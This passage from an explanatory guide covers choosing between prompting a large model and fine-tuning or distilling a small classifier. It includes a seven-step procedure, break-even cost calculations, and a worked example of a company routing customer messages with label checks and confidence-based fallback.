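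2. **Prompt a strong model with the full guidelines, whatever it costs.** On a few hundred messages the cost is trivial. This shows roughly how well instructions alone can work.
3. **If it isn't accurate enough, read the errors.** If they come from a rule nobody wrote down, write it down. If nobody can state the rule, put labelled examples in the prompt. If that fails too, the information probably exists only in past cases, as with customers who are about to cancel, and the team has to train. Go to step 6.
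4. **If it is accurate enough, try cheaper and faster models with the same prompt.** Include a typed decision model if the answers form a fixed list, and an open model if the data can't leave the company. Stop here if one of them passes the test and meets the limits on time and cost.
5. **Calculate the break-even point.** Use the cheapest prompted model that passed, the cost of mistakes, an estimate of how often the rules will change, and a falling price. If training doesn't pay for itself within about a year, keep the prompt, unless it's too slow or breaks a rule about data. Those are limits, and no saving makes up for missing them.
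6. **Look for labels that already exist before buying any.** Old tickets, past decisions and corrected outputs cost far less than new annotation. Pay for annotation when none of these cover the task, or when the labels must be independent of a model, as they must in a test set.
7. **Train the smallest model that might work, and compare it with the prompt on messages that neither has used.** Keep the labels and the guidelines even if it loses.

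The one-year cut-off in step 5 is a judgement, and a company with steady rules and a large volume could reasonably wait longer.

Corbitt (2024), whose company OpenPipe specialised in fine-tuning, gave similar advice in *The GenAI Maturity Curve*, a talk also titled "You Probably Don't Need Fine-Tuning". Corbitt recommended fine-tuning only when there is a demonstrated need, and training on prompts collected from real use.

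Steps 6 and 7 often lead to a hybrid, in which the team starts with a prompt and collects training data while using it. Suppose the routing company does this. When a message reaches the wrong department, the agent there forwards it, and the software records where it ends up. After three months the company has 300,000 messages labelled with their final department, without having bought any labels. The fixed cost of training falls from $5,000 to $3,500, all of it for engineering, and the break-even point falls from 2.5 million calls to 1.75 million.

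Some of the records will be wrong. A billing agent who gets a technical question may answer it instead of forwarding it, so the message will stay labelled as billing. Training on such records would teach the new model the prompt's mistakes. The company should therefore have its agents check a random sample of several hundred records, including messages that nobody forwarded, and correct any recurring type of error before training. It should also read its provider's terms, because some providers restrict the use of outputs to train other models.

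Sellers of tools for this kind of distillation advertise large savings. *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, by Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues for the software company TensorZero, reports that small models trained on a large model's best outputs could beat the large model for as little as a thirtieth of the cost. That is the best case, and TensorZero wants people to try its software, but the independent results on distillation point in the same direction.

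Once the small model works, the company can use it for the messages it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to a prompted model. If 15% of messages go to the prompted model at $0.002 each, prompting costs an average of $0.0003 per message across all messages, 85% less than prompting for every one. The company can set the confidence threshold by using the gold set to measure how often the small model is wrong at each confidence level.

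A trained model can also assign a high probability to the wrong answer when a new topic comes up. If the company starts selling gift cards, the small model may send every question about them to returns with a probability of 0.97, because the old messages that mention gifts were mostly about sending them back. With a prompted model, somebody can add gift cards to the prompt on the day they go on sale. If the company also sends a random 1% of all messages (about 1,000 a month) to the prompted model and checks where the two models disagree, it should notice the problem within days. It would also have the start of a training set for the next version.
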